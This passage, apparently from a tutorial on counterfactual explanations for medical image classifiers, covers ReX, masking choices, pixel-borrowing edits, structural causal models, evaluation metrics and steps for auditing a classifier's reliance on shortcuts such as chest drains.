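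Suppose masking sets a feature of the effusion classifier to 0. Patient C's lung base alone gives a score of 1.2 − 3.5 = −2.3, the drain alone gives 3 − 3.5 = −0.5, and the two together give 0.7. The prediction stays positive only when both are present, so the sufficient explanation includes the drain. The nearest realistic counterfactual for the same patient did not reveal this shortcut because it changed only the opacity.

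A sufficient explanation can also hide a shortcut. A patient with an opacity of 0.95 and a drain has a score of 3.3, which is a probability of 0.96. The lung base alone scores 0.3, so it is a sufficient explanation without the drain. It is also a complete one, since the drain alone scores −0.5. But the drain raised the probability from 0.57 to 0.96. Kelly and Chockler's remedy is to require the visible pixels to keep at least a fraction δ of the original confidence. With δ = 0.9, the visible part must reach a probability of 0.87, so the explanation has to include the drain. They introduced the threshold because confidence can fall sharply while the label stays the same. In one washbasin photograph, the sufficient pixels kept the label with a confidence of 0.04, compared with 0.6 for the whole picture.

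The label is also guaranteed only while the rest of the image stays masked. Kelly and Chockler found a small set of pixels that was enough for the label "ladybug", but uncovering a few more pixels changed the label to "newt".

### How ReX searches for an explanation

An image with n pixels has 2^n sets of pixels, far too many to test. Chockler and colleagues therefore wrote a program, ReX, that finds approximate explanations in six steps:

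1. Divide the image at random into four rectangles, and run the classifier on the 14 combinations that show some of the rectangles but not all.
2. Give each rectangle a responsibility of 1/k, where k is the number of rectangles in the smallest sufficient explanation that contains it. A rectangle that is enough by itself gets 1, and two that are enough only together get 1/2 each. A rectangle in no sufficient explanation gets 0.
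3. Divide the rectangles that have some responsibility into four again, and repeat. If two rectangles are enough only together, keep one visible while dividing the other.
4. Stop when a rectangle has fewer than 10 pixels or when all four have the same responsibility.
5. Start again from other random divisions, 20 in all, and average the results for each pixel.
6. Mask the whole image, then uncover the pixels in order of responsibility until the original label returns.

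To find a complete explanation, ReX also masks the same pixels in the original image at each step and continues until that image loses the label.

For ResNet50, a common type of network, the search took about six seconds per photograph and the explanations covered 3–4% of the image. For a vision transformer, another type, they covered 14–22%, so a large explanation may reflect the classifier's design more than the disease. The search works best when the evidence is concentrated in one place. If a disease affects both lungs evenly, all four rectangles may have the same responsibility from the start, and the ranking would remain coarse.

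Medical images are harder for such tools than photographs. In *MRxaI*, Blake, Chockler and colleagues (2023) used MRI scans of brain cancer to compare Grad-CAM with several tools that need only a classifier's predictions. One of these, ReX, performed as well as Grad-CAM, but most of the others were unsuitable. Several of ReX's developers ran this comparison, so an independent one would be stronger evidence.

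### What to put under the mask

The masking value can change the explanation. If the mask is mid-grey, a masked lung base counts as an opacity of 0.5 instead of 0. With only the drain visible, Patient C's image then scores 2 + 3 − 3.5 = 1.5, so the drain becomes the whole explanation. With a paler mask of 0.9, even the fully masked image scores 0.1, so the classifier would report an effusion with nothing visible, and the sufficient explanation would be the empty set.

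No single mask value is neutral for every disease. Black suits the effusion example because healthy lung is dark on an X-ray, but air outside the lung is dark too, so a black mask could imitate a pneumothorax. Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, describe the same problem with Integrated Gradients, an attribution method that compares each pixel with a baseline image. In pressure recordings of the oesophagus, low values can mark missing contractions. A baseline of zeros then matches the disease, and the method gives no weight to the region that matters. They recommend using a realistic healthy version of the patient's own image as the baseline. This baseline represents the absence of disease, but it is itself a counterfactual, so producing it requires the generator that Kelly and colleagues wanted to avoid.

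Navaratnarajah, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *3D ReX*, tried three masking values on a classifier that separates brain scans of stroke patients from those of healthy people. Masking with zeros produced explanations close to the stroke lesions, masking with patches from a healthy scan produced explanations elsewhere in the brain, and masking with the average intensity produced nothing interpretable. Closeness to the lesions doesn't make zeros the right choice, because an explanation should show what the classifier uses, which may not be the lesion. The stroke and healthy scans came from different datasets, so the classifier might have partly recognised the dataset, and the explanations away from the lesions could be a sign of this. The test was too small to tell whether it did, but it is a good reason to try more than one masking value and to distrust an explanation that appears with only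 one.

Masking also explains little when the software reports no disease. In the effusion example, the fully masked image is already classified as negative, with a score of −3.5, so the sufficient explanation of every negative prediction is the empty set. Kelly, Chockler and Blake observe in *Explaining Negative Classifications of AI Models in Tumor Diagnosis* (2025) that a clinician could describe the signs of a tumour that a scan lacks, but existing tools cannot point to absent features. An explanation of a negative prediction has to add something to the image.

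### Borrowing pixel values from a diseased image

Kelly and colleagues take what they add from other patients. They first collect images that the classifier labels diseased, for example from its training data, and run ReX on each to store its explanation. Given a new image that the classifier labels healthy, their method then works as follows:

1. Find the nearest diseased image in the collection, measured by straight-line distance between pixel values.
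2. Take the pixel values in that image's explanation, remove duplicates and sort them.
3. Place a small rectangle on the healthy image, at the centre of the other image's explanation or wherever the user chooses.
4. Move each pixel in the rectangle one step towards the closest value in the list, and run the classifier.
5. If the label has not changed, move the pixels further. If the image gets too far from the original, start again with a larger rectangle.
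6. When the label changes, smooth the edges of the patch and return the image. If no rectangle works, return nothing.

Suppose three pixels in the rectangle have brightness values of 0.20, 0.35 and 0.40, and the list from the diseased image is 0.55, 0.60 and 0.80. The method first moves all three pixels towards 0.55, then towards the higher values. It therefore copies the brightness of the diseased tissue but not its shape or texture, and it tends to even out the differences between neighbouring pixels. The result may look like a pale smudge where a radiologist would expect a tumour with a particular outline.

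This method has advantages for an auditor. It needs no generator, training or gradients, so a hospital can apply it to software that returns only a label. Every borrowed value comes from a known image. In Kelly and colleagues' tests, the edits also stayed closer to the original images than those of a GAN and a diffusion model.

Choosing the region to edit lets an auditor ask a more specific question. In one of their examples, the classifier missed a tumour in a brain scan, but a small change was enough to produce the label "tumour". This suggests that the classifier was close to detecting it. But the classifier might have responded to the same change anywhere in the brain, so an auditor should repeat the edit in healthy tissue. If the label changes there just as easily, the first result is only weak evidence that the classifier was close to detecting the tumour.

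The method is deterministic only once the collection of explanations exists. ReX starts from random divisions, so rebuilding the collection with different ones could change the explanations and the edits that depend on them. The published procedure also smooths the patch after the last run of the classifier. Smoothing could undo the change of label, so anyone who uses this step should run the classifier again on the finished image.

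A greater drawback is that the result depends on the reference images. Suppose the effusion classifier correctly labels a patient with an opacity of 0.3 and no drain as healthy. If the nearest diseased image is patient C's X-ray, whose explanation includes the drain, the method may borrow the drain's values. If no patient in the collection has a drain, the method can't borrow such values and will probably brighten the lung base. The same classifier would then appear to rely on a shortcut in one hospital and on fluid in another. Searching from several near neighbours, instead of only the nearest, would make this dependence visible.

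Even when the method copies from a drain, it transfers a rectangle of bright pixels rather than a tube. Whether the classifier treats that rectangle as a drain depends on how it handles images unlike those in its training data. A crude patch avoids the influence of a generator, but the test may instead measure the classifier's response to crude patches. Edits to whole pieces of tissue are less prone to this problem. *Explainable AI for Computational Pathology Identifies Model Limitations and Tissue Biomarkers* introduces HIPPO, a method that changes patches of tissue in microscope slides. Experiments with HIPPO showed that classifiers of breast cancer metastasis may overlook small tumours and that tissue without tumour can mislead them.

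Kelly and colleagues describe their method only for turning a "healthy" image into a "diseased" one. The method can't simply be reversed, because a healthy image has no useful explanation to borrow from. When the software reports that a patient is ill, they instead offer the sufficient or complete explanation, which marks the pixels that led to that result but does not generate a healthy version of the image.

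### Equations for the causes of an X-ray

ReX relies on the fact that covering one pixel leaves the others unchanged. In a patient, however, one change can cause others. For example, an effusion can push the heart aside or lead clinicians to insert a drain. A structural causal model represents these causal relationships.

Each variable in the model has an equation, x := f(causes of x, u), in which the noise u stands for everything else that affects x. A causal graph records which variables are causes of which. For a chest X-ray, a simple model might be:

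sex := u_s

age := u_a

disease := f_d(age, sex, u_d)

image := f_x(age, sex, disease, u_x)

*Deep Structural Causal Models for Tractable Counterfactual Inference* (Pawlowski, Castro and Glocker, 2020) used neural networks for the functions, which made such models practical for images. The networks learn from images paired with records of the other variables. Answering a "what if" question then takes three steps. Abduction infers the noise from what is known about the patient. Action replaces one equation with a chosen value, such as disease := 0. Prediction runs the equations again with the same noise.

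The arithmetic is easy to follow if the image consists of a single number, the opacity of the lung base:

opacity := 0.002 × age + 0.05 × sex + 0.5 × disease + u

Here disease is 1 for an effusion and sex is 1 for a woman, whose breast tissue can make the lung base look paler. A 70-year-old woman with an effusion has an opacity of 0.80. Abduction gives u = 0.80 − 0.14 − 0.05 − 0.50 = 0.11. Action sets disease to 0, and prediction gives 0.14 + 0.05 + 0.11 = 0.30. This result is specific to her because it keeps her u of 0.11, whereas the average healthy woman of 70 would have an opacity of 0.19 if the noise averages zero.

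Changing her age is more complicated because age also affects the disease. Suppose an effusion occurs when 0.005 × age + u_d is more than 1, and u_d is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Then 35% of 70-year-olds and 20% of 40-year-olds have one. Because the woman has an effusion at 70, her u_d must be above 0.65, but at 40 she would have needed a value above 0.80. The probability that she would still have had an effusion is therefore 0.20/0.35 = 0.57. Her opacity at 40 would have been 0.74 with the effusion and 0.24 without it, so a single picture of her at 40 would not show this large uncertainty. Some models avoid the complication by assuming that age does not affect the disease. *Robust image representations with counterfactual contrastive learning* (2024), for example, treats the causes of the image as independent of one another, so changing the age would leave the effusion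 in place.

For a full image, part of the noise becomes a code z, as in the autoencoders described earlier. In the simplest version that Pawlowski and colleagues use, the counterfactual image is

x′ = x + [μ(z, new causes) − μ(z, actual causes)]

where μ is the average image that the decoder predicts from the code and the causes. The formula adds only the difference between two decoded images to the original scan, so fine details of the scan survive even if the decoder blurs them. This also preserves anything the decoder cannot draw. If neither decoded image shows the drain, the difference leaves those pixels alone, and the drain stays in the "no effusion" image. A weak autoencoder in Latent Shift has the opposite fault of erasing the drain before any edit begins.

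The decoders in this early work had limited capacity and suited low-resolution images. De Sousa Ribeiro, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *High Fidelity Image Counterfactuals with Probabilistic Causal Models*, replaced them with a hierarchical autoencoder, which has several layers of codes, to produce more detailed images. They also used mediation analysis, which divides the effect of a cause into a direct part and a part that passes through another variable.

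This division helps with patient C. Suppose the causal model includes the drain as a variable caused by the disease. Removing the disease then removes both the fluid and the drain, and the diagnostic classifier's score falls from 0.7 to −3.5, a total change of 4.2. Removing the fluid but keeping the drain lowers the score to −0.5, a change of 1.2. The remaining 3 points come from the drain. An auditor can separate the two effects this way only if someone has recorded which patients in the training data had drains.

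The diagnostic classifier plays no part in making these images, so its prediction may not change, which is an advantage for an audit. If the causal model has removed the effusion convincingly and the classifier still reports one, the classifier is responding to something else. Auditors can't discover this from an image that a method has adjusted until the prediction flips.

### When the causal model is wrong

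The calculation depends on a correct causal graph. If the graph includes the drain but lacks an arrow from disease to drain, the model will show a healthy chest with a drain in it. If the drain is missing from the graph, the network will probably learn that drains are part of what an effusion looks like. The "no effusion" image may then be right, but users can't hold the drain fixed.

Pawlowski and colleagues also assume there are no hidden common causes. Severely ill patients are more likely to have an effusion and more likely to have their X-ray taken in bed with a portable machine. Suppose the portable machine adds 0.10 to the opacity, and technicians use it for 80% of patients with effusions and 20% of the others. A model that omits both the severity of illness and the machine will add 0.10 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.06 to its estimate of an effusion's effect on opacity. It will lower the woman's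 opacity by 0.56 instead of 0.50, to 0.24. In a full image, the edit would also remove some of the look of a portable X-ray. If the diagnostic classifier relied on that look, its prediction would change, and the auditor would wrongly conclude that the classifier had responded to the fluid.

A correct graph and complete data may still not determine the answer for an individual, a problem known as non-identifiability. Suppose that the noise in the opacity equation is symmetric around zero, and change +u to −u only for patients with an effusion. Both versions predict the same distribution of opacities among healthy patients and among ill ones, and the same average effect of 0.5, so no one could tell them apart using X-rays from different people, however many there were. But under the altered version, the 70-year-old woman has u = −0.11, and her opacity if she were healthy would be 0.08 instead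 of 0.30. Earlier or later scans of the same patient would help, although other things also change between visits.

De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues address a related ambiguity. Several codes can fit the same image equally well, so abduction may choose the wrong one. In one of their two designs, the distribution of the codes depends on the causes of the image, which narrows the choice. They also check the results for effectiveness, which means that a variable takes the value the user sets, and composition, which means that setting a variable to its existing value changes nothing. A model that fails either check is faulty, but one that passes both may still have the wrong graph, because both properties hold in every causal model, including models that misdescribe the patient.

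Training can also cause attribute amplification, in which changing one attribute of an image exaggerates others that should have stayed the same (Xia, Roschewitz and colleagues, 2024, *Mitigating attribute amplification in counterfactual image generation*). Suppose that developers train the image model using a network that estimates the patient's sex, and that this network gives the woman's original X-ray a probability of 0.8 for "female". The user asks only for the effusion to disappear. If training penalises any probability p below 1 by −log p, the unchanged appearance incurs a penalty of 0.22, which the model can reduce by making the chest look more typically female. Using 0.8 as the target would remove this pressure. The extreme targets in GANterfactual created a similar pressure to exaggerate disease.

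Amplification matters most when the diagnostic classifier responds to sex, because a change in its prediction after the effusion is removed could then come partly from the exaggerated anatomy. Developers should measure every recorded attribute in such images, not only the one they changed, before using them in an audit.

### What an auditor and a clinician can use

Structural causal models also assume that every variable in the equations is known for the patient, including the disease. An auditor reviewing old cases with confirmed diagnoses has this information. The auditor can ask whether the software would still have reported an effusion if the patient had never had one, or whether it would have missed the effusion in an otherwise identical patient of the other sex. Answering these questions requires a model of how the image arises, and the accuracy of the answers depends on that model's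 assumptions.

The clinician does not yet know whether the patient has the disease, but it would be a mistake to enter the software's own prediction as the diagnosis. For example, Patient B has pneumonia but no effusion, and the opacity at the lung base is 0.95. If the software falsely reports an effusion and the hospital enters that report, the causal model subtracts 0.5 to remove the effusion and displays a lung base with an opacity of 0.45. The classifier labels the new image negative, and the clinician sees an effusion that appears to clear up, although the patient never had one.

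Before the diagnosis is settled, the clinician can use evidence about the classifier. When the software reports disease, a complete explanation with a confidence threshold can show whether the report depends partly on a drain. When it reports no disease and the clinician suspects a lesion in a particular place, the method of Kelly and colleagues can test how small a change there would have altered the answer. They have not yet tested whether clinicians find the edited images useful, and a patch that isn't shaped like a lesion may be hard to interpret. An auditor can work with such a patch, because the auditor is studying the classifier's response. A generator may be more useful to a clinician who needs to recognise what changed, provided someone has checked its images against the classifier.

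## Checking that the counterfactual describes the classifier

A chest drain may disappear from a counterfactual X-ray because the classifier relied on it or because the generator is bad at drawing drains, and the altered image looks the same in both cases. Every method that uses a generator has this problem, and the generator-free method of Kelly and colleagues has a milder version of it because its edits depend on the reference images. Developers can reduce the doubt by measuring how often the prediction flips and how much the image changes, but the most informative checks involve changing the classifier and seeing whether the edits change too.

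### Flip rate by class and direction

An image that leaves the prediction unchanged is not a counterfactual, so the flip rate is the minimum requirement. To measure it, run the classifier on every altered image and count the flips separately for each original class and each target class. An overall figure can hide a method that fails in one direction, as it did for GANterfactual. Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, found the same imbalance when they used a diffusion model to add or remove signs of diabetic retinopathy in photographs of the retina. They varied a penalty on distance from the original photograph:

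| Distance penalty | Flip rate, healthy to diseased | Flip rate, diseased to healthy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 95.9% | 73.0% |
| 0.5 | 98.6% | 86.0% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 94.0% |

Adding a few small lesions was enough to turn a healthy retina into a diseased one, but the opposite change required removing lesions across the whole image. Lowering the penalty to 0.2 removed most of the remaining lesions but also altered the blood vessels. With five grades of disease instead of two, the classifier gave the requested grade a probability of at least 0.85 when that grade was healthy, mild or moderate, but less than 0.25 when it was one of the two most severe grades, which were rare in the training data.

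The rates in the table come from 73 healthy and 100 diseased photographs that the classifier labelled correctly. Ilanchezian and colleagues left out the 27 it mislabelled, yet a clinician most needs a good explanation when the prediction is wrong. Developers should report the flip rate for wrong predictions separately.

A high flip rate can also come from adversarial examples, which change the classifier's output through invisible pixel patterns. *Looking in the mirror* (2025) tests for this by blurring the altered image slightly to destroy such patterns, then running the classifier again. A large drop in the flip rate after blurring suggests adversarial edits, although in medical images blurring may also erase real signs that are only a few pixels wide.

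Another test uses independent classifiers. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) discards any flip that an independently trained classifier does not reproduce. Žigutytė and colleagues ran three other classifiers on their edited tumour tiles, and all three predictions moved in the intended direction. Such agreement makes adversarial patterns less likely, but using it as a filter could remove the images an auditor most wants. Removing the drain from patient C's X-ray changes the effusion classifier's prediction but not that of a classifier that ignores drains, so the filter would discard the image that exposes the shortcut. When classifiers disagree, someone has to look at what changed before discarding the image.

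### Distance from the original

L1 and L2 are two of the four common measures of proximity. L1 is the sum of the absolute changes in pixel values, and L2 is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If one pixel changes by 0.8, both distances are 0.8. If 16 pixels change by 0.05 each, L1 is still 0.8 but L2 is only 0.2. For the same total change, L2 is therefore smaller when the change is spread faintly over many pixels than when it is concentrated in a few.

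The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and pattern within small windows of the two images. It equals 1 for identical images, so papers often use 1 − SSIM as a distance. Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) passes both images through a trained network and compares the network's internal responses, with 0 for identical images. LPIPS matches human judgments of similarity better than pixel distances do, but its developers showed this on ordinary photographs. Kelly and colleagues reported LPIPS but did not use it to search for counterfactuals, because it introduces another black box.

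A flip rate means little without a distance limit, because a method could reach 100% by always returning another patient's scan. Kelly and colleagues therefore count an edit as successful only if the prediction changes and the edited image's distance from the original is below a threshold t, and they plot the success rate for many values of t. In the tests in *Looking in the mirror*, the methods with high flip rates were often those that moved furthest from the original, so comparing flip rates alone would mostly have measured how much each method changed the image.

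*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* leaves out distance scores on the grounds that an edit made of many small changes scores well but tells the user nothing, whereas a readable edit changes one factor clearly. The effusion classifier supports this objection, since any distance limit below 1 would accept a slightly clearer lung base but exclude the removal of the drain. However, dropping the limit would let in the other patient's scan. It seems better to report success over a range of limits and describe what changed in the images that succeed only at the larger ones.

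### Plausibility

Asking specialists is the most direct way to find out whether an altered image could come from a real patient. Ilanchezian and colleagues asked six ophthalmologists and four AI researchers to pick out the generated image from sets of three, where the other two were real. Guessing would be right 33% of the time. The participants were right 36.3% of the time for the diffusion model's retinal photographs. For an older method without a generator, the ophthalmologists were right 90.4% of the time.

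The diffusion model did worse on optical coherence tomography, which shows the retina in cross-section. The ophthalmologists identified 66.7% of the scans that it had altered to look healthy. The model had filled the cavities left by disease with normal-looking tissue but had not restored the thickness of the layers. Such failures are useful to know about because the generator cannot show the reader a feature it cannot draw, even if the classifier depends on that feature.

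Asking raters to choose among three images is less prone to bias than asking them whether each image is real. In the blinded test of MoPaDi, raters tended to call doubtful tiles real, which increases the share of synthetic tiles that pass.

Ilanchezian and colleagues also asked five ophthalmologists to grade 20 real and 20 generated photographs for retinopathy. They graded 81% of the real photographs and 78% of the generated ones correctly. But the generated photographs were ones that more than five participants in the earlier test had mistaken for real, and 40 photographs are too few to rule out a sizeable difference in accuracy. Even a larger study of this kind would only establish that the images show the intended disease, so a generator that added textbook lesions without using the classifier would still pass.

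To avoid asking specialists about every image, developers compare whole sets of images by computer. The usual measure is the Fréchet inception distance (FID). A network called Inception converts each image into a list of features, and FID compares the features of the generated images with those of real ones. With a single feature it would be

FID = (μ_real − μ_generated)² + (σ_real − σ_generated)²

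where μ is the average and σ the standard deviation. Suppose the feature is lung-base opacity, and real healthy images have an average of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.10. Generated images with the same average but a standard deviation of 0.02 would have an FID of 0.0064 instead of 0, because they vary too little.

FID describes a set of images as a whole, so one impossible X-ray among a thousand barely affects it. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) points out that FID also tends to be too low for counterfactuals, because they share most of their pixels with the real images they came from. Split FID corrects for this by comparing the counterfactuals with real images other than their originals.

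Inception also learned its features from photographs. Žigutytė and colleagues therefore calculated similar distances with two networks trained on tissue slides, but for newly generated tiles, not edited ones. Geiger and colleagues used the features of the diagnostic classifier itself. This suits their purpose of finding a good baseline for an attribution method, but it is a poor test for adversarial edits, because an edit that fools the classifier may well do so by moving these same features towards the target class, and it would then score as realistic.

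A density model estimates how probable an input is under the training data, so it can score each counterfactual separately. *CEL* (2026), a library for comparing counterfactual methods on tabular data, measures plausibility this way. For images, the score would again depend on a second trained model.

### Changing the classifier

A generator that added textbook signs of disease to every healthy scan would often change an accurate classifier's prediction. The edited scans could stay close to the originals and might convince specialists. Developers can detect such a generator by replacing the classifier and checking whether the edits change.

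The idea comes from research on saliency maps. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes two versions. In one, the tester replaces the classifier's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the last to the first, and recomputes the explanation at each stage. In the other, the tester trains a classifier on randomly assigned labels, so it cannot learn the disease. If an explanation still outlines the disease, the outline must come from somewhere other than the classifier. The saliency method Guided Backpropagation failed the first version because its maps became noisier but kept the same clear outlines throughout.

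Väth, Frühwald and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, applied the test to counterfactuals of ordinary photographs, such as a cheetah altered to become a leopard. They used a diffusion method to explain a network with random weights. As expected, none of the edits changed that network's output to the requested class. But five trained classifiers assigned between 14% and 23% of the edited photographs to the requested class, so the method had produced some recognisable images of that class even though the network it was explaining had not learned any classes.

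The cause was a second, "robust" classifier, trained to resist adversarial attacks. The method steers mainly with this classifier's gradients because those from ordinary classifiers are noisy. A step called cone projection keeps the direction within 30° of the explained classifier's own gradient. When Väth and colleagues removed the robust classifier, the five classifiers recognised at most 4% of the random network's images as the requested class.

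The helper had a similar effect on trained classifiers. For AlexNet, an early image network, 99% of the edits flipped the prediction with the helper and 98% without it. But other classifiers also assigned between 32% and 43% of the edits to the requested class with the helper, and between 3% and 10% without it. Most of what made these images recognisable therefore came from the helper, not AlexNet. Väth and colleagues recommend discarding every edit that does not flip the explained classifier's prediction. This would have removed all the random network's images but hardly any of AlexNet's.

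Ilanchezian and colleagues used the same kind of helper classifier for their retinal photographs, so the realism that impressed the ophthalmologists is partly due to a classifier other than the one being explained. They also found that when only the ordinary classifier steered the diffusion model, the model added barely visible lesions to healthy retinas but still removed lesions from diseased ones. The added noise probably erases small lesions, which the model then replaces with ordinary retina. A lesion's disappearance may therefore reveal little about the classifier. A simple control is to run the diffusion model without steering, which shows which lesions disappear regardless of the classifier.

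Testing the method on a retrained classifier is more specific than testing it on a random one. Developers could retrain the effusion classifier on X-rays without drains, so that it gives the drain no weight. GANterfactual would also need new generators. If the method still deletes drains from the images of patients like C, the deletions come from the generator. Passing the test shows that the edits depend on the classifier, but that dependence could still be misleading.

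### Planting a shortcut

To test whether an explanation is correct, testers need a classifier whose shortcut they already know. Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023), in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, made such classifiers by adding an artefact to chest X-rays and training networks to detect an enlarged heart. The artefact was a hospital tag in the lower left corner, a set of bright vertical lines or an oblique band hiding part of the image. They added it to 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the diseased training images and to none of the healthy ones. The test images contained the artefact in the same proportions, so test accuracy did not reveal the shortcut. Accuracy rose with the proportion of diseased images containing the artefact and was almost perfect at 100%.

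Sun and colleagues scored each explanation on confounder sensitivity, the share of the artefact's pixels that are among the 10% of pixels the explanation ranks highest. If a tag covers 400 pixels and 300 of them rank that high, the score is 0.75, whereas a random ranking would score about 0.1. They also measured the correlation between the explanations of the same X-ray with and without the artefact, which should be low when the artefact decides the prediction. They calculated both scores only on images whose prediction changed when they added or removed the artefact, to be sure the classifier had used it.

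The best results came from SHAP, which estimates how much each region contributes to the prediction, and Attri-Net, a classifier with built-in explanations. SHAP found the tags very well but had trouble with the lines. Guided Backpropagation failed because its sensitivity was similar whether or not the training data contained the artefact.

Latent Shift was the only method in the test that generates counterfactuals for an existing classifier, and it was not among the best two. This is weak evidence against counterfactuals in general, because the scores apply to heat maps, which leave out much of what a reader could see in the altered image, and because an autoencoder trained on ordinary X-rays may be unable to reproduce an artificial tag. Attri-Net also contains a counterfactual generator, but it computes its prediction from the generator's output, so the generator is part of the classifier.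 This avoids the problem of explaining a classifier with a second model, but it means replacing the software that needed explaining.

An explanation should also stop showing a shortcut once the classifier stops using it. In a follow-up, *Attri-Net* (2024), sensitivity to a planted tag fell from 0.747 to 0.002 after the developers guided the model away from the tag. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) includes a control for false alarms in a benchmark of clothing pictures on photographic backgrounds. One version of the benchmark has no shortcut related to the label, and in the others the shortcut is associated with the label to varying degrees.

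Some later tests change only the shortcut and measure the classifier's response. *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (2023) proposes training classifiers on three datasets that differ in how strongly the shortcut is associated with the label, then comparing each classifier's confidence before and after the edit. If the test is valid, confidence should change most for the classifier trained on the strongest association. *RoentMod* (2025) notes that nobody knew whether RadEdit, an existing editor of chest X-rays, could identify shortcuts.

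Methods with a generator need an extra comparison. A generator trained on contaminated images may learn that tags go with disease and delete both together, whatever the classifier uses. Testers can separate the two models by contaminating their training data independently:

| Classifier | Generator's training images | Correct result | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| uses the tag | contain tags | the tag disappears in at least some images | the tag always stays, so the method misses the shortcut |
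| ignores the tag | contain tags only with disease | the tag stays | the tag disappears, a false alarm caused by the generator |
| uses the tag | contain no tags | the tag disappears only when the edit begins | the tag is already missing from the unedited reconstruction |

The classifier trained on clean images (middle row) is the control most worth adding, because a false alarm there would look exactly like a real discovery.

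### Reruns and other methods

Two runs of the same method may explain the same prediction differently. An evaluator can check for this by running the method with several random seeds, then with a retrained generator, and recording which feature changes each time. Even a deterministic method such as MoPaDi might produce a different edit with a retrained autoencoder, because the latent code would be different.

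A counterfactual may stop working when the classifier is retrained, even on the same data. Forel, Parmentier and Vidal (2022), in *Don't Explain Noise*, study this problem in classifiers that combine many randomly trained parts, using tables of data instead of images. They search for changes that are likely to work for both the original and the retrained classifier, and find that these need to be only slightly larger. Such robust counterfactuals would help a developer decide whether a training procedure is sound, but a hospital with one fixed classifier needs to know how that classifier behaves, including any quirks that arose by chance in training.

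Two runs can give different counterfactuals and both be correct, as with patient C's prediction. We can check by making each change separately and running the classifier. If the prediction flips both times, both features belong in the explanation. If removing only the drain has no effect, the edit that seemed to work by removing it must also have changed something else that nobody noticed.

Väth and colleagues suggest measuring variety as the average LPIPS distance between several counterfactuals of one image, but they did not do so because it required too much computation. Generating their 92,400 images without repeats had already taken about two days on four A100 graphics processors. LPIPS also would not distinguish counterfactuals that remove different features from ones that differ only in texture, so someone still has to identify the changes.

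### A comparison of six methods

Kelly and colleagues compared six methods on two existing classifiers, one for brain tumours in MRI scans and one for malignant skin lesions. They used all 560 brain images and 277 skin images that the classifiers had labelled negative, including missed tumours. The six methods were GANterfactual, MoPaDi, and four that borrow pixels from diseased images. Two of these four were versions of their own method, based on either sufficient or complete explanations, and the other two were naive versions that paste the borrowed explanation straight into the image.

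| Result | Brain MRI | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|
| Complete-explanation version | 85% success at LPIPS 0.25 and at 1 − SSIM of 0.20 | 67% success at LPIPS 0.48 and at 1 − SSIM of 0.21 |
| GANterfactual | most predictions flipped, but no image was within the L1 or L2 limit | higher success than the complete-explanation version, but only at loose limits |
| MoPaDi | predictions flipped, but much further from the originals | higher success than the complete-explanation version, but only at loose limits |
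| Similarity among the altered images | GANterfactual's far more alike than the originals, MoPaDi's less alike | GANterfactual's and MoPaDi's more alike than the originals |

The outer limit for each distance was the 99th percentile of distances between images in the same dataset. Measured by L1 and L2 distance, GANterfactual therefore changed every brain scan more than replacing it with another scan usually would. The four borrowing methods kept the altered images about as varied as the originals.

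Kelly and colleagues interpret the similarity of the GAN's images as a sign that the generator learned a shortcut, making every scan resemble one kind of picture that flips the classifier. They add that shortcuts in the classifier may have made this worse. This is plausible, because a generator that kept each patient's anatomy and altered only one feature would have left the scans about as different from each other as before. The GAN's similar images are useless for explaining an individual prediction, even though nearly all of them count as flips.

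The comparison is less conclusive about which method to choose. Kelly and colleagues proposed the winning method and ran both rivals at their default settings. The skin dataset has only 1,250 images, which is few for training a generator, so the result may reflect the small dataset more than a weakness of GANs. MoPaDi normally steers its edits with a classifier built on its own encoder. If it did so here, one classifier guided the edits and a different one scored them.

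The measures also favour a method that edits a small rectangle and stops when the image gets too far from the original. The LPIPS limit of 0.48 on the skin images is generous, since the edits in Väth and colleagues' study averaged between 0.26 and 0.38, although LPIPS values for photographs and medical images are only roughly comparable. The 560 brain images are slices from a dataset of 110 patients, so they are not independent tests. No clinicians took part. A planted shortcut would have tested whether the edits describe the classifier correctly, which closeness to the original does not establish.

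### Realism against closeness

The comparison reflects a disagreement about what makes a counterfactual good. Kelly and colleagues argue that the most informative image for an audit is one that stays close to the original and that the classifier accepts as diseased, and that a highly realistic image may hide the evidence the classifier used. For instance, if a generator adds a complete tumour, with swelling and displaced tissue, a reader can't tell that a slightly brighter patch would have been enough to change the classifier's decision. Ilanchezian and colleagues mention an earlier GAN whose realistic retinal images began to show signs of the target disease before the classifier changed its decision.

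An unrealistic counterfactual image may test the classifier on something no patient's scan will ever look like. A classifier's response to a bright rectangle in a brain scan is part of how it behaves, but it may not affect any real diagnosis. An auditor who treated every such response as a fault would spend time on problems that never occur in practice.

The usual scores cannot establish whether a counterfactual describes the classifier. *Looking in the mirror* found that L1, LPIPS and FID ranked methods in much the same order, although FID is supposed to measure realism and the other two closeness to the original image. This would be expected if FID mainly measured how much of the original image is kept. A barely altered scan is close to the original and looks real, whether the alteration is a meaningful sign or an adversarial pattern.

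The two kinds of image work better in sequence for an audit. A close edit is an easy way to find a candidate feature, such as a brighter patch near the skull. The auditor can then look for real scans with and without that feature, or have a generator draw it realistically, and check whether the prediction still changes. If it changes only for the crude patch, the fault is unlikely to affect patients. This sequence takes too long for a clinician with one scan and a few minutes, so the developers have to check the edits beforehand and show only the kinds that passed.

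## Finding out what a diagnostic model depends on

A counterfactual image shows one change that alters a classifier's prediction for one case. Auditors collect such changes over many cases to find out which features the classifier depends on in general. They can do this before or after a hospital starts using it. They can look at hundreds of images and repeat a test when the result is unclear.

### The steps of an audit

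1. Draw a random sample of images from the kind of patients the classifier will serve, and add extra wrong predictions and extra cases from small patient groups.
2. Generate counterfactual images in both directions, and discard those that do not flip the prediction.
3. Ask experts what differs between the images in each pair, without telling them which one the classifier calls diseased or which features anyone suspects.
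4. Count how often each difference recurs, and in which direction.
5. Sort the recurring features into signs of the disease, shortcuts and features of unknown meaning.
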